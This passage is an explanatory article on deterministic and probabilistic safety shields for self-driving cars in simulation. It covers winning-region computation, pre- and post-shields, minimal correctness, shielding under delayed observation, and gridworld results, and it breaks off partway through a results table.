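# Deterministic and probabilistic safety shields for autonomous driving in simulation

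## What is a safety shield for a self-driving car?

A safety shield is software that sits between a car's driving policy and its pedals. The driving policy is the controller, often a neural network, that chooses commands from what it observes. The car it controls is called the ego car. At every step, the shield checks whether the policy's next command could lead to a collision and, if so, replaces it. The shield enforces a safety specification, which is a formal statement of the states the ego car must avoid, above all collisions, and it contains nothing about routes, comfort or fuel.

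Safety shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically how a system will behave. Researchers have tested them on self-driving cars mostly in simulation. A central source is *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025) at Graz University of Technology, which tested two kinds of shield in driving simulators. A deterministic shield rules out collisions within its model of the world, while a probabilistic shield allows a small chance of one.

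### One control cycle

Take a car creeping through a car park, one of the settings in the thesis. Sensors report the car's speed and the position of a nearby pedestrian. From these readings the policy computes a pedal command between −1 and 1: a negative number presses the brake, a positive one the throttle, and the size of the number says how far. Suppose the policy proposes 0.5, half throttle. Before the command reaches the pedals, the shield matches the sensor readings to a state in its model and looks up whether half throttle is acceptable in that state. If it is, the command passes unchanged. If it isn't, the shield sends something else, perhaps half brake. The car moves, the sensors report again, and the loop repeats. Whenever the shield changes what the policy would have done, that is an intervention. (In the car park the shield could change only throttle and brake, and steering commands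 always went through.)

Before the drive, the designers analyse the combinations of state and command in the model once and store the results in a table. During the drive, the shield does little more than look up the right entry.

A shield's verdict on an action depends on what could happen next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because past some point braking can't stop it in time. The paper computes a shield for a simpler case, a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. The level is still safe at that point, but three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody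 draws any water. For a car, the braking distance plays the same role as the valve's three seconds.

### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Many driving policies are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action, the learner receives a new observation and a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. An obvious way to make such a policy safe is to subtract a large penalty from the reward for every crash.

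This discourages crashes but does not rule them out. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the learner has to explore to find out what its actions do, and some of what it tries will be dangerous. Even after it stops exploring and takes the action it rates highest, that action is not guaranteed to be safe, because the rating is an estimate from experience and the learner has little experience of rare situations.

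Alshiekh and colleagues trained a toy car, with and without a shield, to drive clockwise round a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. If it hits a wall, it receives a penalty and restarts. Without a shield, the car collected more and more reward during training but was still crashing at the end. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. The shield took two seconds to compute, which reflects how simple the task was, with fixed walls and no other traffic. The experiment therefore illustrates the principle but provides little evidence about real driving. In a small grid world with bombs, they also found that an unshielded learner given large penalties for unsafe actions ended up with less reward than the shielded one.

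### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act at either of two points in the loop.

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before the policy chooses one. Suppose the model has five pedal commands (hard brake, gentle brake, coast, gentle throttle, hard throttle) and a pedestrian is walking some way ahead. The pre-shield allows only the first three, and the policy picks coasting because it rates that highest of the three.

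A post-shield acts after the policy has chosen an action. In the same scene, the policy chooses gentle throttle, the post-shield classifies this command as unsafe, and the car brakes gently instead. If the policy had chosen to coast, the post-shield would not have changed the command.

Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable in theory. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn one into the other. The choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged form the list of actions that a pre-shield allows, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once someone adds a rule for replacing forbidden choices. In practice, a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and only some popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield only overwrites commands, so it also works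 with a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes several. The replacement can be a fixed action, such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest, which changes the policy's behavior least. When no action meets the safety requirement, the paper's pre-shield offers the least risky actions available, which keeps the car moving under some control but no longer within the limit that the designers set.

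Post-shields complicate training too. If the policy selects throttle and the shield brakes instead, Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the resulting reward to braking. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a policy trained behind a post-shield may still choose unsafe actions, because the shield always replaced them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### The model that the shield consults

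The explanation so far has relied on a model of the car and its surroundings. A state in that model describes what matters for safety at one moment, such as the ego car's speed and a pedestrian's position relative to the car. An action is a command the policy can give.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, but the algorithms behind these shields need a finite set of values, so discretisation replaces the continuous values with such a set. In Cano Córdoba's car park, for example, the shield rounds distances to the nearest two metres, so a pedestrian 11.3 metres ahead counts as 12 metres ahead. It also rounds each pedal command to the nearest of a few representative settings. Coarse steps keep the model small enough to analyse, but an error of up to a metre matters when a person is standing in front of the car. Cano Córdoba compensates by building some uncertainty into how the modelled car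 moves.

Such a model is usually a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, braking from 4 metres per second might reduce the speed to 2 metres per second with probability 0.8 and leave it unchanged, after rounding, with probability 0.2. The model also assigns probabilities to the pedestrian's next step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters. The safety specification marks the states in which the car and pedestrian collide as bad.

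The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the car's destination. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) report that the safety-relevant parts of their models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models, and that the analysis would have been infeasible without this reduction.

### Two kinds of guarantee

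For a deterministic shield, the designers drop the probabilities and plan for the worst case, which turns the model into a game where the car's surroundings are its opponent. If the car starts in a safe state, the shield guarantees that no behaviour the model allows can lead to a collision. It must therefore guard against an event with a one-in-a-billion chance as strictly as against one that happens daily.

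Heck and colleagues point out that if nearly every action carries some tiny risk, a shield that must rule out all risk may block nearly every action. A car that must stay safe whatever any pedestrian might do, for example, might have to stay parked. Jansen and colleagues add that there may be no policy that meets such an absolute requirement.

A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities of unsafe outcomes and intervenes only when the risk passes a threshold. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi whose chance of colliding with other cars should stay within 0.5%. Such limits usually cover a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time a small recurring risk becomes a near certainty, and the shield would end up almost as strict as a deterministic one.

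The usual probabilistic shields don't guarantee that the risk over a whole drive stays within the limit, because they check each action separately. Könighofer and colleagues discuss an example with a limit of 10% over four steps, in which one of the two available actions carries a 10% risk each time. A shield without memory can allow this action at every step, because the risk would stay within the limit if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep the total risk within the limit, but they prove that any such shield must interfere with at least one safe policy. Readers told that a car has a probabilistic shield therefore also need to know whether the limit applies to a single decision or to the whole drive.

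Both kinds of guarantee are theorems about the model, and they hold on the road only to the extent that the model is accurate. If pedestrians only walk in the model and a real one sprints, the proof does not cover the case. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield wins the game as soon as the world does something the model excludes, and nothing further is required of it. Cano Córdoba states that the behaviour of his deterministic shield is undefined in such situations. Building an accurate model also takes much of the work. Pranger and Könighofer count this among the main reasons why few people outside formal methods have used shields, since it requires expertise in specialised modelling languages and a good sense of which details can safely be left out.

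### From traffic lights to driving simulators

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered digital circuits too complex to verify in full. They proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small component that enforces a few critical properties while the circuit runs. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The real controller may handle sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield needs only three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red before green switches from one road to the other. Bloem and colleagues required that a shield always enforce the properties and change the controller's output as little as possible, and later shields kept both requirements.

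Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, and Jansen and colleagues added probabilities in work that first appeared in 2018 and was presented at a conference in 2020. Their experiments used the arcade game Pac-Man and warehouse robots, while the taxi was only a written example. Avoiding traffic collisions was a common motivation for this research, but Cano Córdoba says his thesis was the first to use such shields in realistic driving simulators.

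He used two simulators. One was CARLA, an open-source simulator in which a program can drive a virtual car among other cars and pedestrians. He added deterministic shields to CARLA's default driver and tested them in scenarios with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

Prescan is a proprietary simulator from Siemens for testing automated vehicles. A researcher in the European project FOCETA used its virtual car park to combine a probabilistic shield with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. He compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when the estimated time to a collision becomes too short.

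## How does a deterministic shield rule out a collision?

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a crossing blocked by a stopped lorry. The car may halt at the stop line but must not pass it. Every half second, the driving policy picks one of three commands: accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², or keep a constant speed.

Braking from speed v at this rate takes v²/4 metres, so a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at once. If it coasts for one step first, it covers 5 metres before braking and needs 30 metres in total. If it accelerates for one step, it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s, from which braking takes 30.25 metres, for a total of 35.5. The car can therefore safely brake or coast when it is 32 metres from the line, but at 28 metres it has to brake.

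This formula is enough to rule out a collision between one car and a lorry that never moves, and some other safety filters rely on similar safe-distance formulas. A formula is much harder to find when there are several road users who can each speed up, slow down or stop. A deterministic shield instead uses an algorithm that works on any finite model, and the lorry example is small enough to check that algorithm by hand.

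### A game against the surroundings

The algorithm treats driving as a safety game between the ego car and everything around it. In Cano Córdoba's definition, the game consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a list of possible transitions, and a set F of safe states. In an agent state, the car chooses an action, which leads to exactly one environment state. In an environment state, the surroundings can make any move that the model lists, which leads to the next agent state. Every state has at least one move, so the game can always continue. The car loses as soon as the play leaves F, and wins if it never does.

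Each of the car's actions has only one result, so the model has to include any uncertainty about how the car responds to a command in the environment's moves. For example, if the brakes might be weak, the environment's move determines how weak they are.

In the lorry example, a state consists of the distance to the line, the speed, and whose turn it is. It is enough to measure distance in quarter-metre steps and speed in whole metres per second, because every command then takes the car exactly from one grid point to another. Distances up to 120 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s give about 10,000 combinations. F contains every state in which the car has not passed the line. The lorry is stationary, so the environment's only move is to do nothing.

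The state has to include speed because, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) note in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, a car one metre from a wall is safe when parked but lethal at high speed. They start from positions alone and derive the car's motion from its recent positions. The difference between two successive positions gives the speed, three positions give the acceleration, and four give the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A shield can then also enforce speed limits or cap the force on the passengers. To enforce a limit on acceleration, it has to store two past positions, and the paper proves that fewer are not enough in general.

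### Computing the winning region

The winning region W is the set of states from which the car can stay safe for ever, whatever the surroundings do. The algorithm finds it by starting with all the safe states and removing those that turn out to be hopeless:

1. Set W₀ = F.
2. From Wₙ, remove every agent state in which no action leads to a state in Wₙ, and every environment state in which at least one move leads out of Wₙ. The states that remain form Wₙ₊₁.
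3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. The remaining set is W.

The two removal rules differ because the car chooses its own actions but not the environment's moves. It therefore needs only one safe action, but every move the environment could make must be safe.

Each round of the algorithm removes agent states, together with the environment states that lead to them. When the car drives at 10 m/s towards the lorry, it covers 4.75 metres in the next half second even under braking, so the first round removes all states at that speed with distances below 4.75 metres. The car would then be doing 9 m/s and would cover another 4.25 metres in the following step, so the second round removes distances below 9 metres. The third round moves the boundary to 12.75 metres and the fourth to 16. The gains shrink as the car slows down, and the boundary reaches its final value of 25 metres in the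 tenth round. This equals the stopping distance from the formula, although each round checks only one step ahead.

The rule for environment states applies when the surroundings can act in more than one way. Suppose the crossing is clear, but a lorry could pull onto it at any moment. A car is 20 metres from the line, travelling at 10 m/s. If the lorry pulls out, the car can't stop in time, so the algorithm removes this environment state, even though the lorry's other move, waiting, would be harmless. Under this model, a car has to approach a clear crossing as carefully as a blocked one, until it is so close that it will be across before the lorry's next turn. Much of the caution of deterministic shields comes from this rule.

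The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many states and each round except the last removes at least one. After removing a state, an efficient program re-examines only the states that lead to it. The algorithm of Cano and colleagues passes conflicts backwards in this way. According to Cano Córdoba, the computation needed to solve a safety game is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The lorry example needs very little computation, but adding a second car with its own distance and speed would increase the number of states from 10,000 to about 100 million.

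### Why the protection has no time limit

The algorithm stops when another round would change nothing. At that point, every agent state in W has at least one action that leads to a state in W, and every move from an environment state in W leads to a state in W. This proves, without simulating long drives, that a car that starts in W and always picks such an action never leaves W. Since W contains only safe states, the car never collides.

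Within the model, however the car drives from a removed state, it can avoid a collision only if the surroundings don't force one. From a state removed in round one, the surroundings can force a collision in the next turn. From a state removed in round two, they can force the car into a state removed in round one, and so on for later rounds.

The car can also always stay inside certain other sets of states, such as the set in which it keeps twice its stopping distance from the line (50 metres at 10 m/s). A shield built on this set would prevent collisions just as reliably. But the algorithm never removes a state that belongs to such a set, so W contains all of these sets and is the largest of them. The size of the set affects how often a shield intervenes.

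### Why checking the next step for a collision fails

A simpler shield might check only whether the proposed command causes a collision within the next half second. Suppose the car is 28 metres from the line at 10 m/s and the policy keeps coasting. The distance falls to 23 metres, then 18, 13, 8 and 3, and each of these steps passes the check. At 3 metres the shield rejects coasting, but even under braking the car travels 4.75 metres in the next half second and crosses the line at more than 9 m/s.

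Looking two or three steps ahead is not enough to rule out every collision. This is the same as stopping the algorithm after a few rounds, when the boundary at 10 m/s is still at 9 or 12.75 metres instead of 25. Higher speeds need more rounds, so no small fixed number works for all speeds.

F and W differ because of momentum, as a variant of the car between two walls in Cano and colleagues shows. If the car can choose any displacement up to some maximum in each step, and outside disturbances are always smaller than that maximum, it can stay off the walls from any point between them, provided the road is wide enough. F and W are then the same, and checking the next step is enough. Once the car's acceleration is limited, it can no longer avoid a wall if it is already close and approaching too fast.

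Looking one step ahead is enough if the shield compares the next state with W instead of F, because W already accounts for the steps that follow. Shields for systems without a finite table work the same way. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method called VRL, whose shield for a quadcopter predicts the next state under the proposed command and puts it into a polynomial. If the result is positive, the state may lie outside a region that the designers have proved safe, and a simple verified controller takes over.

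### From the winning region to a shield

Once W is known, the shield needs only one rule. In agent state s, it allows every action that leads to a state in W:

ξ(s) = {a ∈ A : a leads from s to a state in W}

This rule ξ is the maximally permissive strategy. It never lets the play leave W, so it is a winning strategy. It is also the most generous one, because any action it leaves out would lead to a state from which the surroundings can force a collision, and no winning strategy could include that. The rule depends only on the present state, so the shield doesn't have to remember how the car got there. For a car at 10 m/s its table reads:

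| Distance to the line | Allowed commands |
|---|---|
| 35.5 m or more | accelerate, coast, brake |
| 30 m to just under 35.5 m | coast, brake |
| 25 m to just under 30 m | brake |
| under 25 m | none |

A pre-shield gives the policy the list ξ(s), and a post-shield takes its replacements from the same list. Between 25 and 30 metres, braking is the only possible replacement. At 35 metres, a post-shield could replace acceleration with either coasting or braking.

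One criterion Cano Córdoba proposes is robustness, the smallest number of steps in which the car could leave the winning region W. If the car coasts from 35 metres before the line, it ends up 30 metres away at 10 m/s, and one step of acceleration would then take it out of W. If it brakes, it ends up 30.25 metres away at 9 m/s, and leaving W would take two steps of acceleration. A post-shield that maximises robustness therefore brakes. Both replacements are safe, and the criterion is only meant to make further interventions less likely.

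The guarantee does not depend on the policy. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) shows that all outcomes of any strategy are safe with a shield in place, and concludes that a learning agent is safe both during and after training. A policy that presses the throttle at random is as safe behind the shield as a good one.

### No correct shield intervenes less

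Cano Córdoba uses a property he calls minimal correctness to define the right balance between two extremes that are both easy to build. One is a shield that prevents every collision by ignoring the policy and always braking, and the other is a shield that never intervenes.

He first defines a shield's interference set for a given policy as all situations in which the shield would forbid or replace something the policy might do. A shield is correct if every policy it shields satisfies the specification. A correct shield is minimally correct if, for any policy, its interference set lies within that of every other correct shield, so that it intervenes only where all the others must too.

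The thesis proves that the shields built from ξ have this property. The proof is by contradiction and goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose some other correct shield lets action a pass in a state s that the car can reach, while the shield built from ξ blocks it.
2. The shield built from ξ blocks a only if a leads to a state s′ outside W.
3. The other shield is correct for every policy, so it is also correct for one that chooses a in s. Behind that shield, this policy takes the car to s′, and the car stays safe from then on, whatever the surroundings do.
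4. But then s′ is a state from which the car can stay safe for ever, so it belongs to W, which contradicts step 2.

In the lorry example, if a shield lets the car coast when it is 28 metres from the lorry, the car ends up 23 metres away, travelling at 10 m/s. No replacement action can then prevent a collision, so the shield is not correct.

The shield therefore never overrides a policy that is already safe against everything the surroundings could do in the model. It may override a policy that has avoided collisions only by luck. Suppose a car drives into a junction where another car could hit it, but the other driver brakes. Cano Córdoba points out that an earlier definition of minimal interference would have required a shield to allow this run, since no collision took place. His definition doesn't require that, because the car passed through a state outside W.

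Minimal correctness has limits. The theorem compares the situations in which shields intervene, not how often they do so, and a shield with the smallest interference set could still intervene more often on a particular drive than a stricter one that intervenes early. The theorem also treats all interventions alike, so lifting the throttle slightly counts as much as an emergency stop. Some specifications have no minimally correct shield. The thesis gives the example of an agent that must press button a at least once, at any time. Any correct shield must at some point force an agent that never presses the button to do so, and will therefore also interfere with an agent that would have pressed it one step later. Collision avoidance does not have this problem because a collision happens at a definite moment, and W marks the last point at which the car can still prevent it.

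Shields that use a smaller safe region than W intervene needlessly. Shi and colleagues criticise VRL for often overriding harmless commands. Their shield, Aegis, compares the policy's command with that of a simple verified controller and intervenes when the two differ by more than a tuned amount. In their tests, both shields prevented all violations, but VRL intervened about 1.5 times as often as Aegis on average. The tests used benchmark control systems, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to cars in traffic, but they show that two shields with the same safety record can differ considerably in how often they intervene.

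### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies only if the car can brake at least as hard as the model assumes. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. When the car is 28 metres from the line and travelling at 10 m/s, the shield correctly brakes at once, but the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and crosses the line at 4 m/s.

Designers can add a safety margin by making the model pessimistic. For their CARLA experiments in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. However, a shield that assumes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² on a dry road starts braking more than 8 metres earlier than it has to.

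Discretisation can also cause errors, because a state that counts as safe after rounding can lie slightly outside the true winning region. In the pedestrian experiments of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, rounding errors occasionally put the car in states where the strategy allowed no action, although the car never violated the safety specification.

The car must also start inside the winning region. If the shield is switched on when the car is 20 metres from the line at 10 m/s, its table has no allowed command. The theory doesn't cover this case, so the engineers have to provide a fallback. Full braking is the obvious choice, and here it would reduce the speed at the line to about 4.5 m/s. An obstacle that appears suddenly can also put a moving car outside the winning region, unless the model accounted for obstacles appearing there.

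Finally, the shield needs an exact and up-to-date reading of the car's state. At 10 m/s, an observation that is half a second old places the car 5 metres further back than it is. If the car is 27 metres from the line but the shield still uses the previous reading of 32, it lets the car coast for another step. The car is then 22 metres from the line and needs 25 to stop.

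## What if the shield sees other road users late?

In the lorry example, the car coasted past the last point from which it could stop because its reading was half a second old. A simple fix is to store the car's recent commands along with the reading. If the latest reading puts the car 32 metres from the line at 10 m/s, and it has coasted for one step since, it must now be 27 metres away, where the table allows only braking. Because the lorry never moves, the reading and the stored commands determine the car's present state exactly, however old the reading is.

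This calculation fails for other road users, because the car has no record of what they have done since the last reading. Suppose a pedestrian can move up to 1 metre in any direction in half a second. If the data are 1.5 seconds old, she may be anywhere within 3 metres of her last observed position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that the car's next commands have to be safe for every position in that area, the size of which depends on the pedestrian's assumed speed and the delay. A shield built for instant observation checks only the observed position, so it can approve a command that would have been safe 1.5 seconds ago but no longer is.

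Some delay is unavoidable. In *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, Larsen and Zimmermann (2025) list causes including the computing time for object recognition in autonomous vehicles, the filtering of noisy sensor data, and the time motors take to respond. Cars that exchange their positions by radio face a further delay because communication protocols limit how often a car may send certain messages, to keep the channel from overloading (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020, *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*).

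The theory combines all these delays into a single delay of δ time steps. Chen and colleagues explain that this works because, if observations arrive n steps late and commands take effect m steps late, the lag between a situation and the response to it depends only on the sum n + m. A delay in the camera therefore has the same effect as an equally long delay in the brakes.

### Commands that are safe in every possible state

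Cano Córdoba distinguishes the observed state, which the latest data show, from the current state, in which the next command will take effect. The current state is δ steps ahead of the observed one, and usually several current states are possible. A command is acceptable only if it is safe in all of them.

A small game from Chen and colleagues shows what this requires. A player moves between three places and chooses command a or b at each turn. At place 1, both commands are safe, and a leads to place 2 and b to place 3. At place 2, command b loses the game, and at place 3, command a does. The safe command at either of these places leads to one of the other two places, chosen by the environment. Without delay the game is easy, because the player only has to choose a at place 2 and b at place 3.

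With a delay of one step, the player has to reason from the last observation and its own last command:

| Observed place | Command since then | Possible places now | Safe command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | a |
| 1 | b | 3 | b |
| 2 | a | 1 or 3 | b |
| 3 | b | 1 or 2 | a |

In the third row, both commands would be safe at place 1 but only b at place 3, so only b is safe at both. The first two rows have the same observation but different safe commands. A player that doesn't store its last command can't tell these two situations apart, so it can't be sure of winning.

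With a delay of two steps, no strategy is certain to win. Suppose the player last observed place 2. The first command since then must have been a and the second b, because these were the only safe choices. If a led to place 3, b has led to place 1 or 2. If a led to place 1, b has led to place 3. The player may therefore be at place 2, where only a is safe, or at place 3, where only b is safe.

In a safety game without delay, exactly one side has a winning strategy, but Chen and colleagues show that under delay there may be none for either side. The player then can't guarantee safety, but the environment can't force a loss either, because the player might guess right every time. So if no delay-resilient shield exists for a car, no controller can guarantee safety with such late data, though the car may still avoid a collision.

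### Adding the delay one step at a time

Chen and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds all the safe commands under a given delay, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues used it to build shields. It solves the game for no delay, then for one step, then for two, and so on up to δ:

1. Compute the maximally permissive strategy ξ₀ for the game without delay, as in the previous section.
2. For delay d, take each observed state s and each sequence y₁, …, y_d of commands that the car may have given since, oldest first. List every state s′ that the next observation could show after command y₁.
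3. Allow only those actions that the strategy for delay d − 1 allows in every state on that list:

 ξ_d(s, y₁ … y_d) = ⋂ ξ_{d−1}(s′, y₂ … y_d), where s′ runs over the list from step 2.

4. Remove dead ends, then return to step 2 with the next longer delay.

The formula works because the next observation will show how the surroundings responded to y₁. After that, only d − 1 commands separate the observed state from the current one, and the algorithm solved that case in the previous round.

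Step 4 is necessary because the intersection can be empty. The car then has no safe command for that combination of observation and past commands, so it must never get into this situation. The algorithm forbids the commands that lead there. This may leave other situations without a safe command, so the algorithm repeats the process for those. In the three-place game with a delay of two steps, places 2 and 3 fail first. Each command at place 1 leads to one of them, so place 1 fails too.

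For the first δ steps of a drive, the car has no observations and must act on its known starting state alone. A separate part of the algorithm finds opening commands that leave the car able to continue safely once observations arrive.

The resulting strategy, ξ_δ, again allows as many actions as possible while guaranteeing that the system avoids unsafe states. Cano Córdoba shows that the shields built from it are minimally correct among shields with the same delay and memory.

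Delays vary from one message to the next. A shield designed for the longest delay, δ steps, also covers shorter ones, because the software can hold early data until it is δ steps old. Chen and colleagues prove that messages arriving out of order therefore make the problem no harder, provided each has a time stamp and none takes longer than δ. The shield can also handle lost messages if there is a limit on how old its latest information can become. If the real delay exceeds δ, the guarantee no longer applies.

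A controller that copes with one delay may still fail at a longer one. But every safety game has a decisive delay, and if the controller can win at that delay, it can win at any longer one too. Chen and colleagues conjectured this, and Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) proved it in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*. In the example of the car in front of the stationary lorry, the controller can win at any delay because stored commands can make up for data of any age.

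### Why longer delays cost so much

Each entry in the shield's table now combines an observed state with the last δ commands. If A is the set of commands, each state has |A|^δ possible command sequences. Three pedal commands give 3 sequences for a delay of one step, 9 for two steps and 27 for three. The robot in the experiment below has 25 possible moves, which give 25, 625 and 15,625 sequences for the same delays.

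Cano Córdoba puts the cost of the whole computation at the order of

δ · |S| · |E| · |A|^μ

where |S| is the number of states in which the car has to act, |E| is the largest number of moves available to the surroundings in any state, and μ is the number of stored commands. When the shield stores every command since the observation, μ equals δ, and the cost grows exponentially with the delay.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in every game. Chen and colleagues argue that when copies of the three-place game are nested inside each other, the memory that a winning strategy needs grows exponentially with the delay. A more direct method, which turns the delayed game into one large game without delay, has the same worst-case complexity as their algorithm. Their algorithm has the advantage of discarding states early, since a state that the car can't handle with a short delay is also one it can't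 handle with a longer delay. In their benchmarks, even a simple program based on this idea was faster than the best existing tools once the delay was more than trivial. The program that Cano Córdoba and colleagues wrote in C++ was faster still, mostly because of the implementation, but its computing time also grew exponentially with the delay.

Storing fewer commands makes the table smaller, and the thesis extends the algorithm to this case. When a command is missing from memory, the algorithm has to account for every command it could have been, which makes the shield more cautious. Suppose the shield in the lorry example stores no commands, and its latest reading, one step old, puts the car 32 metres from the line at 10 m/s. If the car has accelerated since then, it is now 26.75 metres from the line at 11 m/s and needs 30.25 metres to stop. No command is safe in that state, so the shield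 cannot allow any, even if the car actually coasted and could still brake in time.

Cano Córdoba proves a general version of this. With a delay of δ steps and a memory of μ commands, the car can be safe only if the observed state is at least δ − μ + 1 steps away from leaving the winning region. For the car at 10 m/s with a delay of one step, this rules out every reading below 35.5 metres if the shield has no memory. With a memory of one command, the shield can still keep the car safe at a reading of 25 metres, provided the car has been braking.

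Fixed time steps also help keep the problem solvable. Larsen and Zimmermann studied games in continuous time and proved that no algorithm can solve all of them if any number of commands can be waiting to take effect. With a limit on that number, an algorithm exists, but its running time is doubly exponential. In their example, a delayed command works only if the timing of events is predictable enough. A box on a conveyor belt spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and a piston has to push it off at the fourth. The controller can schedule the push 22 seconds ahead. When the box reaches the second station, it is certain to be at the fourth between 20 and 24 seconds later, so scheduling the push at that moment works. If the box may spend 6 to 10 seconds at each station, there is no time at which it is certain to be at the fourth, and no strategy succeeds.

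### How a post-shield picks a replacement

When a post-shield blocks a command, it may have several safe replacements to choose from. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways of scoring states, and the shield picks the action that leads to the best scores.

The controllability of a state is the longest delay under which a shield can still keep the car safe from that state, given suitable past commands. A state outside the winning region scores −1. Because long delays require a lot of computation, the designers cap the score at a chosen delay. A shield that maximises controllability steers the car towards states where late data are less dangerous.

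The other score is robustness, the distance in steps to the edge of the winning region, which does not depend on the delay.

Both scores are defined for individual states, but under delay the shield can't determine which state the car is in. It therefore follows every path the surroundings could have taken since the observation, extends each with the proposed replacement and the surroundings' next move, and averages the scores of the final states. A state counts once for each path that reaches it. This treats all paths as equally likely, although real pedestrians may favour some over others. If the assumption is wrong, the shield may choose a poor replacement but not an unsafe one, because it chooses only among actions that ξ_δ already allows.

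The example in the thesis uses a grid 7 fields wide and 9 high. The controller and the environment take turns moving a robot one field up, down, left or right, or leaving it in place. The robot must never enter field (4, 4) or field (6, 7), where the first number is the column and the second is the row, counted from the bottom.

All other fields are controllable for delays of one and two steps. For a delay of three steps, (5, 5), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (7, 8) are no longer controllable. The environment can shift the robot by up to three fields in three turns, so the controller needs three moves that would take the robot more than three fields away from both forbidden fields. No three moves achieve this from (5, 5), which lies between the two forbidden fields.

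Now suppose the delay is one step. The last observation put the robot at (3, 4), directly to the left of the forbidden field (4, 4), and the controller has since moved it up to (3, 5). The environment has also made a move, which the shield can't observe yet, so the robot is either at (3, 5) or on one of the four fields next to it. Moving right is unsafe because it would take the robot from (3, 4) onto (4, 4), and moving down is unsafe because it would do the same from (4, 5). Staying put is unsafe because the environment could push the robot from (4, 5) down onto (4, 4). Moving left or up is safe from all five fields, because it leaves the robot at least two fields away from each forbidden field before the environment moves again.

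Of these two moves, left has the higher expected controllability in Cano Córdoba's calculation, at 74/26 (about 2.85) compared with 73/26 (about 2.81) for up. A post-shield that maximises controllability therefore replaces right, down and staying put with left. The difference is small because nearly every field within reach is highly controllable. Five possible moves in each of two turns would make 25 paths, not 26, but both averages have the same denominator, so left still ranks higher.

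### Why neither score bounds the other

The thesis proves that a state far from danger does not necessarily tolerate long delays, even when the shield stores every command it needs.

In one construction, the environment picks one of two branches, each lasting as many steps as the delay, δ. At the end, the action that is safe in one branch loses the game in the other. The car cannot tell which action to take, because its latest data still describe the state just before the fork. That state has a high robustness, since danger is more than δ steps away from it. The proof then adds stretches in which the environment can keep switching between states that require different actions. These stretches move the danger as far away as desired, but the car still cannot cope with a delay of δ.

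The stationary lorry is an example of the opposite. At 35 metres and 10 m/s, a single step of acceleration would take the car out of the winning region, so the robustness is only 1. But since the lorry can't do anything unexpected, a car that stores its commands can handle any delay, so the controllability has no upper limit. Cano Córdoba's proof uses games like this, where the environment has only one possible move in every state.

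A shield that maximises one score therefore doesn't guarantee any particular value of the other. Robustness takes much less computation because it needs only a single search through the states, whereas controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the cut-off. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used robustness for their shields in the CARLA driving simulator.

### What the delay cost in a gridworld

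The same researchers measured the effect of delay in a different gridworld, which has walls and four dead ends. A robot collects treasures worth one point each, which appear one at a time in random places. A child chases the robot, partly at random, and the shield must prevent them from colliding. The child moves one field per turn. To compensate for the delay, the robot can move up to two fields per turn in a straight line or three in an L shape.

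The table gives averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each for a pre-shield and two post-shields, one that maximises robustness and one that maximises controllability. The 2023 paper included only the post-shields, and Cano Córdoba added the pre-shield in his thesis.

| Delay | Pre-shield: score | Pre-shield: interventions | Robustness: score | Robustness: interventions | Controllability: score | Controllability: interventions |
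|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 117.4 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 41.3 | 85.0 |
| 1 step | 36.0 | 150.4 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 33.9 | 95.9 |
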